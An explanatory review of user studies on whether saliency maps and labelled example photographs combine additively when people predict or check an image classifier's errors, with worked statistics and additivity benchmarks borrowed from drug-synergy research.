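# Do explanations and worked examples combine additively when humans oversee AI decisions?

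## What are people shown when they check an AI's decisions, and what counts as catching an error?

In its simplest form, human oversight of an AI system means that a person looks at individual decisions and stops the wrong ones. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, provides aids for that person. A developer can easily put two or three of these aids on the same screen, where their benefits may add up or overlap, or the aids may interfere with each other.

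In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph of a barn with a weathervane that an image classifier had labelled "flagpole". An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Theirs was a version of ResNet-50, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Somebody overseeing the classifier has to notice the error. People can see without help that the picture shows a barn, but they don't know why the classifier would call it a flagpole or when it will make a similar mistake.

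### The two aids

A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of an input that most influenced the model's output. On the barn photograph, the map marks the weathervane more strongly than the building, which suggests that something has gone wrong.

One way to compute such a map needs nothing from the classifier except its scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random patches of the picture, run the classifier on what remains and record its score for the label in question. After many rounds they average the masks, weighting each mask by the score that the classifier gave with that mask in place. The importance of a pixel λ in an image I is

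$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,]$$

where M is a random mask, I ⊙ M is the picture with the masked parts darkened, f is the classifier's score, and M(λ) = 1 means that the mask leaves the pixel visible. In plain words, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) has the same reading, a pixel's importance is the average score over all the trials in which that pixel was left showing. Suppose the "flagpole" score averages 0.6 when the weathervane is visible and 0.2 when the barn door is. The weathervane then comes out red on the map and the door blue. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 masks per picture, and showed the result either in colours or by blurring whatever mattered little.

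Other methods use the network's internal activity. Grad-CAM, the most common of them, combines the activity of a late layer with the gradient of the score, which measures how sharply the score responds to that activity. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, found Grad-CAM in 57.4% of them. Müller also repeats the criticism that all such maps show which parts of an image affected the model's output but not how the model used them. In an example from *RISE*, a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The map located the mistake, but Petsiuk and colleagues could only guess at the reason, perhaps too few black sheep in the training data.

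The second aid is the labelled example, a case shown with its category and chosen to convey how the model classifies. This is what "worked example" means here. In education research, the term means a problem solved step by step for a student to study, but the flagpole photographs contain no steps. The two ideas are still related. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites the use of examples in teaching as a reason to expect examples to help people understand a classifier.

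There are two main ways to choose the examples. The simpler one is to retrieve nearest neighbours. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) retrieved the three training pictures with the predicted label that were closest to the input, measuring distance in the network's internal features rather than in raw pixels. For the barn, this would produce the three flagpole photographs whose features are closest to those of the barn picture.

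The other way is to select examples that teach. Yang and colleagues, and later Folke and colleagues, used a method called Bayesian Teaching, which requires a model of the learner. For each target picture, they drew candidate sets of four photographs, two flagpoles and two barns, and computed how a simulated learner would classify the target after seeing only those four. In Yang and colleagues' version, the probability that the learner answers "flagpole" is the target's fit to the flagpole pair divided by the sum of its fits to both pairs. A set counted as helpful if that probability exceeded 0.8. When the classifier mistakes a barn for a flagpole, the "helpful" photographs are therefore the ones that make the mistake look natural.

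Both aids therefore start from the AI's answer. The map explains the score for "flagpole", and the neighbours or teaching examples are meant to make that answer understandable. Whether this matters depends on what the experimenter asks people to do.

### Predicting the answer, or judging it

In the prediction task, people predict the AI's answer without seeing it. Yang and colleagues told participants that a robot had learned to classify images and sometimes made mistakes, then showed them the barn and asked whether the robot would say "barn" or "flagpole". The correct response was "flagpole". A variant asks only whether the classifier will get a picture right. The 64 participants in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did this after studying similar pictures. So did the participants in *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues,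 2022), who predicted better once they saw a picture's nearest neighbours.

In the accept-or-reject task, people see the AI's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed them the picture, the predicted label and the network's confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was correct, yes or no. The right response to the barn in this task is "no".

Both tasks include correct trials, on which the AI is right, and error trials, on which it is wrong. A published accuracy on error trials can come from either task, but "catching an error" means something different in each. Suppose someone recognises every barn and assumes that the classifier does too. In the prediction task, this person says "barn" every time and scores 100% on correct trials and 0% on error trials. In the accept-or-reject task, the same person scores 100% on error trials, because anyone who knows a barn will reject "flagpole".

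Yang and colleagues use the term belief projection for this person's assumption that the AI will classify a case as they would. Real participants came fairly close to making the same assumption. Without any aid, they predicted the classifier's answer on 85.26% of correct trials and 32.54% of error trials. (Of the 150 trials, 100 were errors, far more than any usable classifier would make.) On categories they knew well, they did better when the classifier was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they were answering for themselves. The habit also appears with newer language models. In an experiment with GPT-4o, reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people overestimated how closely the model's choices would resemble human ones.

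The characteristic failure in the accept-or-reject task is over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. It differs from projection, in which people rely too much on their own perception to predict the AI. People who over-rely trust the AI over their own perception or have no opinion to set against it, which is common where the categories are hard. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of bird species in which people who saw neighbours from the predicted species accepted 81.5% of the wrong labels. The neighbours looked so much like the bird in question that they made the wrong label more convincing. *PCNN* instead shows one neighbour from each of several likely species, so that people can compare the alternatives. The format of the question may matter too. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for evaluating visual explanations, includes a task designed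 to measure confirmation bias, in which people see one prediction with its explanation and rate their confidence in it.

Only the accept-or-reject task resembles ordinary oversight. A radiologist checking an AI's reading or a moderator reviewing a flagged post sees the AI's decision and either lets it stand or overrules it. Folke and colleagues also describe the goal as having people "catch and veto" the AI's mistakes, although their own experiment used the prediction task. They defend this choice by arguing that people must be able to foresee misclassifications before they can oversee anything. That seems too strong for the barn example, where a glance at the label is enough. It is more plausible when people cannot easily check the AI's answers and have to decide which ones deserve a closer look. Müller argues that tasks focused on the AI remain informative for developers and safety evaluators.

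### When the aid gives the answer away

The prediction task is also open to what is usually called leakage, where a person may be able to infer the AI's output from an aid that was derived from it. For example, someone who has learned nothing about ResNet-50 can see the weathervane highlighted on the barn and choose "flagpole" over "barn". The teaching examples may leak the AI's answer too, because they were selected to lead a learner to it.

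Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied how explanations written as sentences can give away the model's answer. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model answered "exhaustion", and the explanation says the runners are "likely to be exhausted". They estimate that even human-written explanations give the answer away about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. To adjust for this, they split the explanations by whether an observer can get the answer from them without seeing the question, measure how much the explanations in each group improve prediction over the question alone, and average the two results. *ConSim* (2025) handles the problem more bluntly by showing explanations only while the observer is learning, not during the test.

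Saliency maps shown during the test can help participants guess the AI's label, because which pixels are marked depends on the label the AI chose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps its explanations visible during the test on the ground that marking features of the input adds no information to it. This dependence on the label weakens that argument, even though the marked pixels were already in the picture.

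Hase and colleagues do not regard an explanation that leaks the AI's label as a bad one, and in general it need not be. But the leaked information is useless to an overseer, who can already see the label on the screen. Some unknown share of an aid's benefit in a prediction experiment may come from this leakage, and that share would disappear when people use the aid to oversee decisions.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested how far results from one task carry over to the other. They ran both kinds of task with the same 24 photographs of food and a simulated AI that judged whether a plate exceeded a given share of fat. One group predicted the AI's verdict. Another made the judgement themselves with the AI's recommendation in view, which for a yes-or-no question is close to accepting or rejecting it. Each participant who got explanations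 saw two types, one based on similar plates and one listing the ingredients the AI recognised. In the prediction task, people were correct 64% of the time with each type, and 62% preferred the examples. In the decision task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with ingredients. The exact sizes of these differences are somewhat uncertain, because the wording of the explanations differed slightly between the tasks and only 65 people saw explanations in the decision task. Buçinca and colleagues report that a replication gave the same main results.

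They attribute the difference to effort. Predicting an AI's verdict from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but a person making a decision can skip it and go along with the AI, and people tend to avoid mental work when they can. The prediction task therefore tests how much an aid can help someone who uses it, but gives little evidence of whether a busy overseer would use it.

The newest prediction studies replace human participants with language models, which are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that explanations change these language models' predictions only a little, because the models can rely on what they already know about the task, which is similar to belief projection.

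### Two aids at once

To learn whether two aids add up, an experimenter needs four groups: no aid, the map alone, the examples alone, and both. This is a 2×2 factorial experiment. Folke and colleagues ran one, with 40 people in each group and 89 pictures. The quantity of interest is the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{both} - \text{map only} - \text{examples only} + \text{no aid}$$

In an invented example, people catch 30% of errors unaided, 50% with the map and 40% with the examples. The map adds 20 percentage points and the examples add 10, so people with both aids should catch 60% if the benefits are additive. If they catch 52%, the interaction is −8 points and the aids are sub-additive, meaning their combined benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits. If they catch 65%, the aids are super-additive. Whether the benefits count as additive can depend on whether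 they are measured in percentage points or on another scale. Folke and colleagues concluded that the effects in their experiment were not additive.

Testing whether maps and neighbours combine additively requires a group with neither aid, a group with each aid alone, and a group with both. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen gave each participant only one type of aid, because switching between types complicates the training and makes the task harder. That is a sensible reason, but it means the study can't show what a map adds for someone who already has neighbours. The map group was also not strictly map-only, because all participants saw three training photographs of the predicted category before every question.

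Participants given both aids may also see material that neither single-aid group sees. In the design used by Yang and colleagues, unaided participants see one image, participants with the map see two, and participants with examples see five. Participants with both aids see ten, because each of the four examples comes with its own map. An interaction in this design therefore reflects those four extra maps as well as the pairing of the two aids.

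Ten images take longer to look at than five, and an overseer may have hundreds of decisions to get through. In the invented case above, the examples add 10 points on their own but only 2 for someone who already has the map, so those 2 points must justify the extra time and attention. A second aid that helps on its own can easily fail that test. Experiments rarely measure the extra time and attention, though. Only 14.7% of the 68 studies in Müller's review recorded how long people took.

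## What did the experiments on predicting an image classifier find?

Two overlapping teams centred on Rutgers University asked people to predict ResNet-50's answers with a saliency map, labelled examples, both or neither. Yang and colleagues ran the larger experiment and described the two aids as complementary. Folke and colleagues ran the smaller one and found that the benefits were not additive. However, Yang and colleagues never tested for additivity, and their results on the AI's errors fit those of Folke and colleagues fairly well.

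### Explanation as teaching

In both experiments the example photographs came from Bayesian Teaching, in which a teacher favours examples that are likely to lead a simulated learner to the AI's label. Yang and colleagues write the probability of choosing a set of examples D as

$$P_T(D \mid y^*, x) = \frac{f_L(y^* \mid D, x)}{\sum_{D'} f_L(y^* \mid D', x)}$$

where x is the target picture, y* is the AI's label for it, and f_L is the probability that the learner gives x that label after studying D. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate sets, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only three candidate sets for the barn picture, and the learner would say "flagpole" with probability 0.9 after the first, 0.6 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The sum is 1.8, so the teacher picks the first set half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth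 of the time.

In practice, both teams searched only a sample of the possible sets. There are about 100 billion ways to pick two photographs from each of two categories, so Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs per category and searched the resulting million combinations for a set with f_L above 0.8. Folke and colleagues drew 200 sets per picture and took the first that passed the same threshold. No set passed for one of their 90 pictures, which left 89.

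The formula also produces saliency maps if the teacher chooses masks for the target picture instead of photographs. The resulting map is the same weighted average of masks as in *RISE*, apart from how the random masks are drawn. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also treats *RISE* as a special case of Bayesian Teaching. Yang and colleagues explain the averaging with a picture of seven goldfish. A mask that reveals any one fish may be enough for the label "goldfish", but a useful map should reveal all seven.

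The method depends on how closely its simulated learner resembles a person. In both experiments, the learner uses ResNet-50's internal features and replaces only the last layer, so it represents pictures much as the AI does. That is reasonable when people and the network classify a picture the same way. But when the network mistakes a barn for a flagpole, photographs that shift the simulated learner's predictions may not shift a person's.

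Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the simulated learner resembles people to some degree, though apparently not on the AI's errors, where an overseer most needs help. Among participants who saw examples, f_L predicted how well they did on trials where the AI was correct, but not on trials where it was wrong. In a separate study with 74 people, participants preferred helpful examples to deliberately unhelpful ones 64% of the time, but to randomly drawn ones only 53% of the time.

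### What each aid did in the larger experiment

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 25 who spent less than a second per picture. The remaining 631 made 94,582 predictions, about 150 each, and got no feedback on whether they were right. They belonged to 15 groups. Some saw no map, some a coloured map and some a blurred one. Some saw no examples, some helpful ones and some "random" ones. Finally, the two categories had either their real names or only the names "Category A" and "Category B". (These options would make 18 groups, but people with neither real names nor examples could only have guessed.)

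Yang and colleagues picked the "random" examples so that f_L was spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the 150 pictures, so the examples were not entirely random. For about a fifth of the pictures, f_L was below 0.2, and the examples steered the simulated learner firmly away from the AI's answer.

One comparison in the experiment was between people who had both aids and people who had neither. People with real category names, maps and helpful examples correctly predicted 43.98% of the AI's errors, compared with 32.54% for people without aids. When the AI was right, their predictions were less accurate, at 78.90% against 85.26%. Overall accuracy rose from 49.83% to 55.04%, but only because the AI was wrong on two thirds of the pictures. If it had been wrong on one picture in ten and the aids had changed people's accuracy by the same amounts, the aids would have lowered overall accuracy by between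 4 and 5 percentage points.

To separate the aids, Yang and colleagues used logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). It is 0 at 50%, 1 at about 73% and −1 at about 27%, and a coefficient (β) is the amount by which an aid moves it. They fitted error trials and correct trials separately and got these coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

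| Comparison | Error trials | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Map against no map | +0.43 (0.03) | −0.56 (0.07) |
| Any examples against none | +0.02 (0.03) | −0.13 (0.08) |
| Helpful against random examples | +0.06 (0.04) | +0.77 (0.08) |

Maps made people better at predicting the classifier's errors (+0.43 in log-odds) but worse at predicting its correct answers (−0.56). Yang and colleagues describe the loss as smaller than the gain, which can be true in percentage points even though the loss is larger in log-odds, because a given change in log-odds moves a percentage less when it is already near 100%. Starting from the unaided group's accuracy, +0.43 raises accuracy on error trials from about 33% to 43%, and −0.56 lowers accuracy on correct trials from about 85% to 77%. The style of the map made little difference, as the coloured and blurred versions each gave +0.43 on error trials.

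On error trials, people chose between the true category and the AI's wrong label, so being more likely to choose one meant being less likely to choose the other. Yang and colleagues report as further evidence that maps made people less likely to choose the true category, but this is the same result, with the same coefficient of 0.43 and the sign reversed.

The large effect for examples is in the last row of the table, where helpful examples beat random ones by 0.77 on correct trials but made no clear difference on error trials. The claim that examples help people recognise when the AI is right is based on this result. But the random examples were often misleading, and the two kinds of example taken together were no better than none, so some of the 0.77 may be harm from the misleading examples. Yang and colleagues do not report how people with only helpful examples compared with people who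 had no aid.

They also expected the aids to help with different categories. Examples could teach someone who knows little about dogs how a Yorkshire terrier differs from a silky terrier. A map would help someone who already knows what a barn looks like and can tell that a weathervane is a strange thing for the classifier to focus on. Seven raters judged which pairs of categories were familiar. Familiarity made correct answers easier to predict (+1.10) and errors harder to predict (−0.92), which is consistent with belief projection.

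Both aids weakened this pattern. With a map, familiarity reduced people's accuracy by less when the classifier was wrong (the coefficient moved by +0.70), so people became more willing to expect a mistake on a picture that was easy for them. With examples, the larger change came when the classifier was right (−1.01), with people doing better on unfamiliar categories and worse on familiar ones. These results support different uses for the two aids more directly than the main effects do, although the examples in this analysis again include the random ones.

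### Why "complementary" does not mean additive

Yang and colleagues conclude that maps and examples have "separate and complementary functions", with maps exposing errors in familiar categories and examples confirming correct answers in unfamiliar ones. If so, there is a case for showing both. But this doesn't show whether the aids' effects add up on error trials. Testing that requires comparing how people do on those trials with both aids, with one, and with none.

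Two invented sets of results for error trials show the problem:

| Percentage of errors predicted | No aid | Map | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Case B | 25 | 45 | 35 | 35 |

In both cases, people with a map do 10 points better on average than people without one, and people with examples do no better on average than people without them. The two cases therefore look the same in an analysis that reports only these averages. But the benefits are additive only in case A. In case B, each aid helps on its own, and the interaction is 35 − 45 − 35 + 25 = −20 points.

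The regression behind the first two rows of coefficients in the previous table cannot distinguish the cases either. Its equation for a person's log-odds of predicting correctly has this form:

$$\text{log-odds} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{familiarity} + \beta_2\,\text{category accuracy} + \beta_3\,\text{examples} + \beta_4\,\text{map} + \beta_5\,\text{real names}$$

where α is the person's own baseline and category accuracy measures how well the AI does on that category in general. The equation has a single value for examples, β₃, which applies whether or not the person also has a map. It therefore assumes from the outset that the aids add up in log-odds. A test would need a further term that applies only when both aids are present. Yang and colleagues did add terms of this kind for maps with familiarity and for examples with familiarity, but not for maps with examples.

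Yang and colleagues do not report such a test in their supplementary discussions either. Those cover the study of which examples people preferred, a repeat of the main analysis that treats coloured and blurred maps separately, and unaided participants' accuracy on easier and harder categories.

Yang and colleagues did have the groups needed for this analysis. Among participants who saw real category names, 76 had no aid, 136 had only a map, 35 had only helpful examples and 66 had both. They promised to make the raw data public, so another researcher may still be able to run the analysis. In the published figures, the group with maps and helpful examples beat the unaided group by 0.49 on error trials, while the average benefit of maps across the whole experiment was 0.43. The examples may have added very little to the benefit of the map, but we can't be sure without a figure for the map-only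 group.

### The direct test

Folke and colleagues randomly assigned 160 people to the four groups of a 2×2 factorial experiment and included the missing interaction term in their regression. As in the larger experiment, people who had both aids also saw maps for the examples. All the examples had passed the 0.8 threshold, so deliberately poor ones could not affect the comparison.

The 89 pictures covered 30 kinds of object. One third were ordinary ImageNet photographs that the AI had classified correctly, one third were ordinary photographs it had misclassified, and the rest were natural adversarial images it had misclassified. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced two collections of such images, which are real, unaltered photographs selected because classifiers fail on them. The paper reports that a standard network, DenseNet-121, gets only about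 2% right on one of the collections, ImageNet-A. People find most of these pictures easy, so the errors should be especially hard to foresee for anyone who assumes the AI will answer as they would.

The ordinary and adversarial errors involved the same kinds of object but different wrong labels. For example, the AI labelled an accordion a "vacuum" in the ordinary photograph and a "breastplate" in the adversarial one. A difference between the two types of error may therefore come partly from how plausible the wrong label was.

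Folke and colleagues fitted three regressions, each containing the previous one:

1. The first assumed that the aids had no effect. Accuracy could differ only between participants, between the categories the AI had chosen and between the three types of trial.
2. The second added one effect for maps and one for examples, the same on every type of trial. It fitted the responses better (χ² = 45.37 for two added terms, p < .0001).
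3. The third let the effect of each aid vary with the type of trial and let the two aids interact. It fitted better still (χ² = 209.62 for seven added terms, p < .0001).

The last comparison does not by itself test additivity, because four of the seven added terms only let an aid's effect vary by type of trial, and those terms alone could have improved the fit. The evidence that the aids do not combine additively comes from the individual coefficients of the third regression.

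In that regression, adversarial errors are the reference case. The log-odds of predicting one are −1.06 without aids. A map adds 1.01, examples add 0.46, and having both changes the total by a further −0.53. The estimated log-odds for people with both aids are therefore −1.06 + 1.01 + 0.46 − 0.53 = −0.12, a probability of 47%. Folke and colleagues report only the coefficients, but the same arithmetic gives a percentage for every group and type of trial. The last column shows what people with both aids would have scored if the effects had added up in log-odds.

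| Correct predictions | No aid | Map | Examples | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial errors | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| Ordinary errors | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| Correct trials | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% | 79% |

These are estimates for a typical participant and a typical category, so they need not match the raw averages exactly.

The aids were clearly sub-additive on adversarial errors. If their effects had added in log-odds, people with both aids would have predicted 60% of these errors, but they predicted 47%. The interaction was −0.53, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.86 to −0.20. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the regression lets participants differ in overall accuracy but not in how much worse they do on errors. If the effects are added in percentage points instead, the shortfall is about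 11 points. The interaction on ordinary errors was −0.42, and the difference from −0.53 is well within the noise.

On adversarial errors, examples add almost nothing for people who already have a map. Their effect is 0.46 − 0.53 = −0.07, or a drop from 49% to 47%. Folke and colleagues describe the group with both aids as slightly worse than the group with maps alone, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Since the four groups were the same size, the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.12 for this effect, so the real effect of adding examples could be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 4. Examples therefore seem redundant for people who have a map, and there is no good evidence that they do harm. A map still helps people who already have examples, taking them from 35% to 47%, a gain about half as large as the 23 points it brings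 on its own.

On correct trials, by contrast, examples lowered accuracy from 97% to 88%, and people with both aids also scored 88%. The harms of the two aids overlapped, as their benefits did, so having both lowered accuracy by less than the sum of the separate losses. Even so, adding examples to a map lowered accuracy by about 7 points on correct trials and did not improve it on errors. Of the three ways to help people, the map alone gave the highest estimated accuracy on every type of trial.

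This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Yang and colleagues that helpful examples assist people on correct trials. The results must differ partly because Folke and colleagues compared helpful examples with no examples, while Yang and colleagues compared them with random ones. The pictures probably matter too. Unaided people were right on 97% of correct trials in the smaller experiment and 85% in the larger one, which suggests that the smaller experiment used easier categories. Yang and colleagues also found that examples lower accuracy on correct trials when the categories are familiar. People who would have been right anyway have little to learn from four more photographs, and may start to doubt an obvious answer. These percentages don't show whether the aids do more than make people more doubtful.

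The benefit of maps in these two experiments is also unusually clear. Among the studies Müller reviewed, null effects were more common than benefits, and in some studies maps made people perform worse. Müller also reports that maps led people to assume the AI was right and to agree with wrong predictions, whereas in these two experiments maps made people expect more errors. One possible reason is the difference in task, since people who have to guess the AI's answer can't simply agree with it.

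### How much better are maps than examples?

Folke and colleagues say that the improvement on adversarial errors is "about four times larger" for maps than for examples. Their coefficients for each aid alone give a ratio of 2.2 (1.01 divided by 0.46). They don't explain how they arrived at four, but averaging the effect of each aid over people with and without the other aid gives a ratio very close to that.

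| Effect on adversarial errors, in log-odds | Without the other aid | With the other aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.745 |
| Examples | 0.46 | −0.07 | 0.195 |
| Map divided by examples | 2.2 | – | 3.8 |

When effects are additive, the first two columns are identical, so a researcher can report either one. Here the interaction lowers the benefit of each aid by 0.53 in the second column, which is about half of the map's benefit and all of the benefit of examples. The average therefore makes examples look much weaker than they were for people who had no other aid. A developer with room for one aid should use the figure of 2.2. The average is less practical because it measures how much an aid would help if half of its users already had the other one.

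The same averaging affects the larger experiment, in which Yang and colleagues found that examples made no difference on error trials. Of the 419 people who saw examples, 276 also had maps, so the coefficient of +0.02 mostly measures what examples add for someone who already has a map. It doesn't show that examples alone have no effect on error trials.

On ordinary errors, the kind Yang and colleagues used, examples in the smaller experiment raised the log-odds by 0.22 for people without a map and lowered them by 0.20 for people with one. If that pattern is right, weighting the second figure twice as heavily as the first gives an overall effect of about −0.06. This is close to the +0.02 that Yang and colleagues reported, and some of the remaining gap could arise because half of their examples were random. Their null result for examples on errors is therefore compatible with examples that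 help a little on their own and become redundant beside a map. It is equally compatible with examples that never help with errors, and only analyzing the groups separately could distinguish the two.

### Maps for people who already have examples

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alqaraawi and colleagues, addresses half of the question, because all 64 participants saw examples and some also saw saliency maps. The classifier was VGG16, another image network, which the researchers had trained further to recognise 20 kinds of object. Participants predicted whether it would detect a cat in seven test pictures and a horse in another seven.

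Before answering, they could study 12 similar photographs from the training data. The system had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Unlike the teaching examples in the Rutgers experiments, these examples directly showed where the system fails as well as what its categories look like.

People who also saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who saw only the photographs (p = .045). The difference of 5.6 points is less than one extra correct answer in 14. With about 32 people in each group, the confidence interval extends from almost zero to about 11 points, so this is weak evidence that adding maps to examples helps. Both groups still found errors hard to predict. Participants expected the system to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%, which again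 looks like belief projection.

The experiment had a 2×2 factorial design and found no significant interaction (p = .81). The two factors were whether people saw the maps and whether they saw the classifier's numerical scores for each example photograph, so the test did not measure whether maps and examples interact. Everyone saw examples, so we can't know what effect the maps alone would have had, or whether it would have been larger than 5.6 points.

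Alqaraawi and colleagues also placed the maps differently, putting them only on the example photographs and never on the test picture. Participants in the Rutgers experiments might have inferred the system's answer from a highlighted region, but participants here could not. They had to work out from the examples which features mattered to the network and then look for those features in the test picture. This is harder, which may be one reason the gain was small.

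The maps did change what people noticed. When asked what the system was sensitive to, participants with maps mostly named features that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. These made up 83.9% of the features they mentioned, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that this focus could lead people to overlook causes of failure that have no particular location in a picture, such as poor lighting. They also noticed that the maps were nearly useless when the system had missed the animal, because they highlighted almost nothing. People then had to look for the reason for the miss in the photograph itself and in the other examples.

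## Additive on which scale?

Folke and colleagues tested for additivity in log-odds, the scale on which their regression adds effects. Another analyst could instead add percentage points, or multiply the shares of errors that people still miss. Each method gives a different expected result for the group with both explanations and worked examples, so the same observed result can fall short of one expectation while meeting or exceeding another.

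### Four benchmarks

In an invented example, people catch 50% of the AI's errors with no aid, 70% with a map, 70% with examples and 84.5% with both. Out of 100 errors, they miss 50 when unaided, and each aid alone helps them catch 20 of those 50. How many of the 50 they should catch with both aids depends on how much the two sets of 20 overlap.

If the sets don't overlap at all, the aids together rescue 40 errors and people catch 90%. This is additivity in percentage points. Writing p₀ for the share caught with no aid, and p_A and p_B for the shares caught with each aid alone, the benchmark is

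$$p_{\text{both}} = p_A + p_B - p_0$$

The sets may instead overlap as much as chance would produce. Each aid then rescues 40% of the errors that people would otherwise miss, whether or not the other aid is present. The map cuts the 50 missed errors to 30, the examples cut those 30 to 18, and people catch 82%. This is the independence benchmark:

$$p_{\text{both}} = 1 - \frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{1-p_0}$$

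The rule comes from pharmacology, where it is called Bliss independence. Demidenko and Miller (2019) derive the version with a control group in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*. Some cells or animals would die without any drug, so the authors divide the fraction that survives each drug by the fraction that survives in an untreated group. They then multiply the results. In the oversight case, a missed error corresponds to a surviving cell, and the people with no aid are the untreated group.

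If the two sets of 20 are the same errors, the second aid rescues nothing new and people catch 70%. The weakest of the four tests is whether people with both aids do better than this, that is, better than people with the better single aid:

$$p_{\text{both}} > \max(p_A,\ p_B)$$

The log-odds benchmark has no such simple reading in terms of overlap. Unaided, the odds of catching an error are 1 to 1. Each aid alone raises them to 7 to 3, which multiplies them by 2.33. Multiplying by 2.33 twice gives odds of 5.44 to 1, or 84.5%. In general,

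$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{both}}}{1-p_{\text{both}}} = \ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} + \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

This is a natural scale if people weigh the aids as separate pieces of evidence about the same case.

| Benchmark | Target with both aids | How the observed 84.5% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Better single aid | 70% | Above |
| Independence | 82% | Above |
| Log-odds | 84.5% | Equal |
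| Percentage points | 90% | Below |

A researcher could truthfully describe these aids as sub-additive, additive or better than independent.

When both aids help, the independence target is always lower than the other two additive targets, and it is never lower than the score with the better single aid. A result below the independence target is therefore sub-additive on all three scales. Whether the percentage-point or the log-odds target is higher depends on how many errors people catch. If they catch only 10% unaided and 20% with either aid alone, the target is 30% in percentage points, 36% in log-odds and 29% under independence. If people with both aids then catch 33%, the aids are super-additive in percentage points and sub-additive in log-odds.

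Researchers who test combinations of drugs face the same choice. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, describe three of these four benchmarks, calling them response additivity, Bliss independence and highest single agent. They also warn against the common shortcut of claiming a joint effect because two drugs have a significant effect together but neither has one alone. The combination might reach p = 0.049 and each drug alone p = 0.051, which is no real difference. Demidenko and Miller write that synergy still has no agreed definition after nearly a century of use, and a later review, *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma*, lists the same set of methods.

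### Testing the image-classifier results

The next table compares the estimates for people with both aids in the experiment by Folke and colleagues with all four benchmarks.

| Errors predicted | Observed with both | Better single aid | Independence | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial errors | 47% | 49% | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| Ordinary errors | 39% | 44% | 47% | 48% | 49% |

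The group with both aids fell below every target, so the aids were sub-additive on the AI's errors whichever scale is used. The map helped people predict about 23 more of every 100 adversarial errors, and the examples about 10 more. If the aids helped with different errors, people with both would predict 58% of them. The observed 47% is close to what we would expect if the map already helped with nearly every error that the examples could help with. The experiment can't confirm this directly, because each person was in only one group, so we can't see which errors the same person would have predicted with a different aid.

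A gap between a result and its benchmark can also be chance. Demidenko and Miller give the example of water fleas exposed to nickel and copper salts. About 17% more of them would have survived if the two poisons had acted independently, but with so few repetitions the difference was not significant (p = .172). For the adversarial errors, a rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the four groups as equally precise, gives the following:

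- In percentage points, the shortfall is 11 points with a standard error of about 4.
- Against independence, the shortfall is 8 points with a standard error of about 3.

Both shortfalls are larger than chance would easily produce, but the evidence against independence is weaker. If the standard error were one third larger, the 95% confidence interval would include zero. It could well be that large, because the regression probably understates the uncertainty.

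On correct trials both aids did harm, and here the interaction is positive. In percentage points, the separate losses of 2.6 and 8.9 sum to 11.5, while the joint loss is 9.4. The independence benchmark needs reversing for this case, so that each aid spoils its own share of the predictions that would otherwise have been right:

$$p_{\text{both}} = \frac{p_A \times p_B}{p_0}$$

This gives a target of 86%, the same as on the percentage-point scale, and the log-odds target is 79%. The observed figure is 88%, so the joint loss is smaller than expected on all three scales. The size of the interaction is much less certain than its sign, since it is 9 points on the log-odds scale and 2 points on the other two.

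### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) raised the general problem about experiments on memory. In its example, people recall fewer items after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in another. The experimenter measures the probability of a correct response, so whether people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop depends on how that probability relates to the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four rising curves that might connect the two. With two of the curves, people do forget faster in that condition. With the third, they forget equally fast in both, and with the fourth, they forget more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

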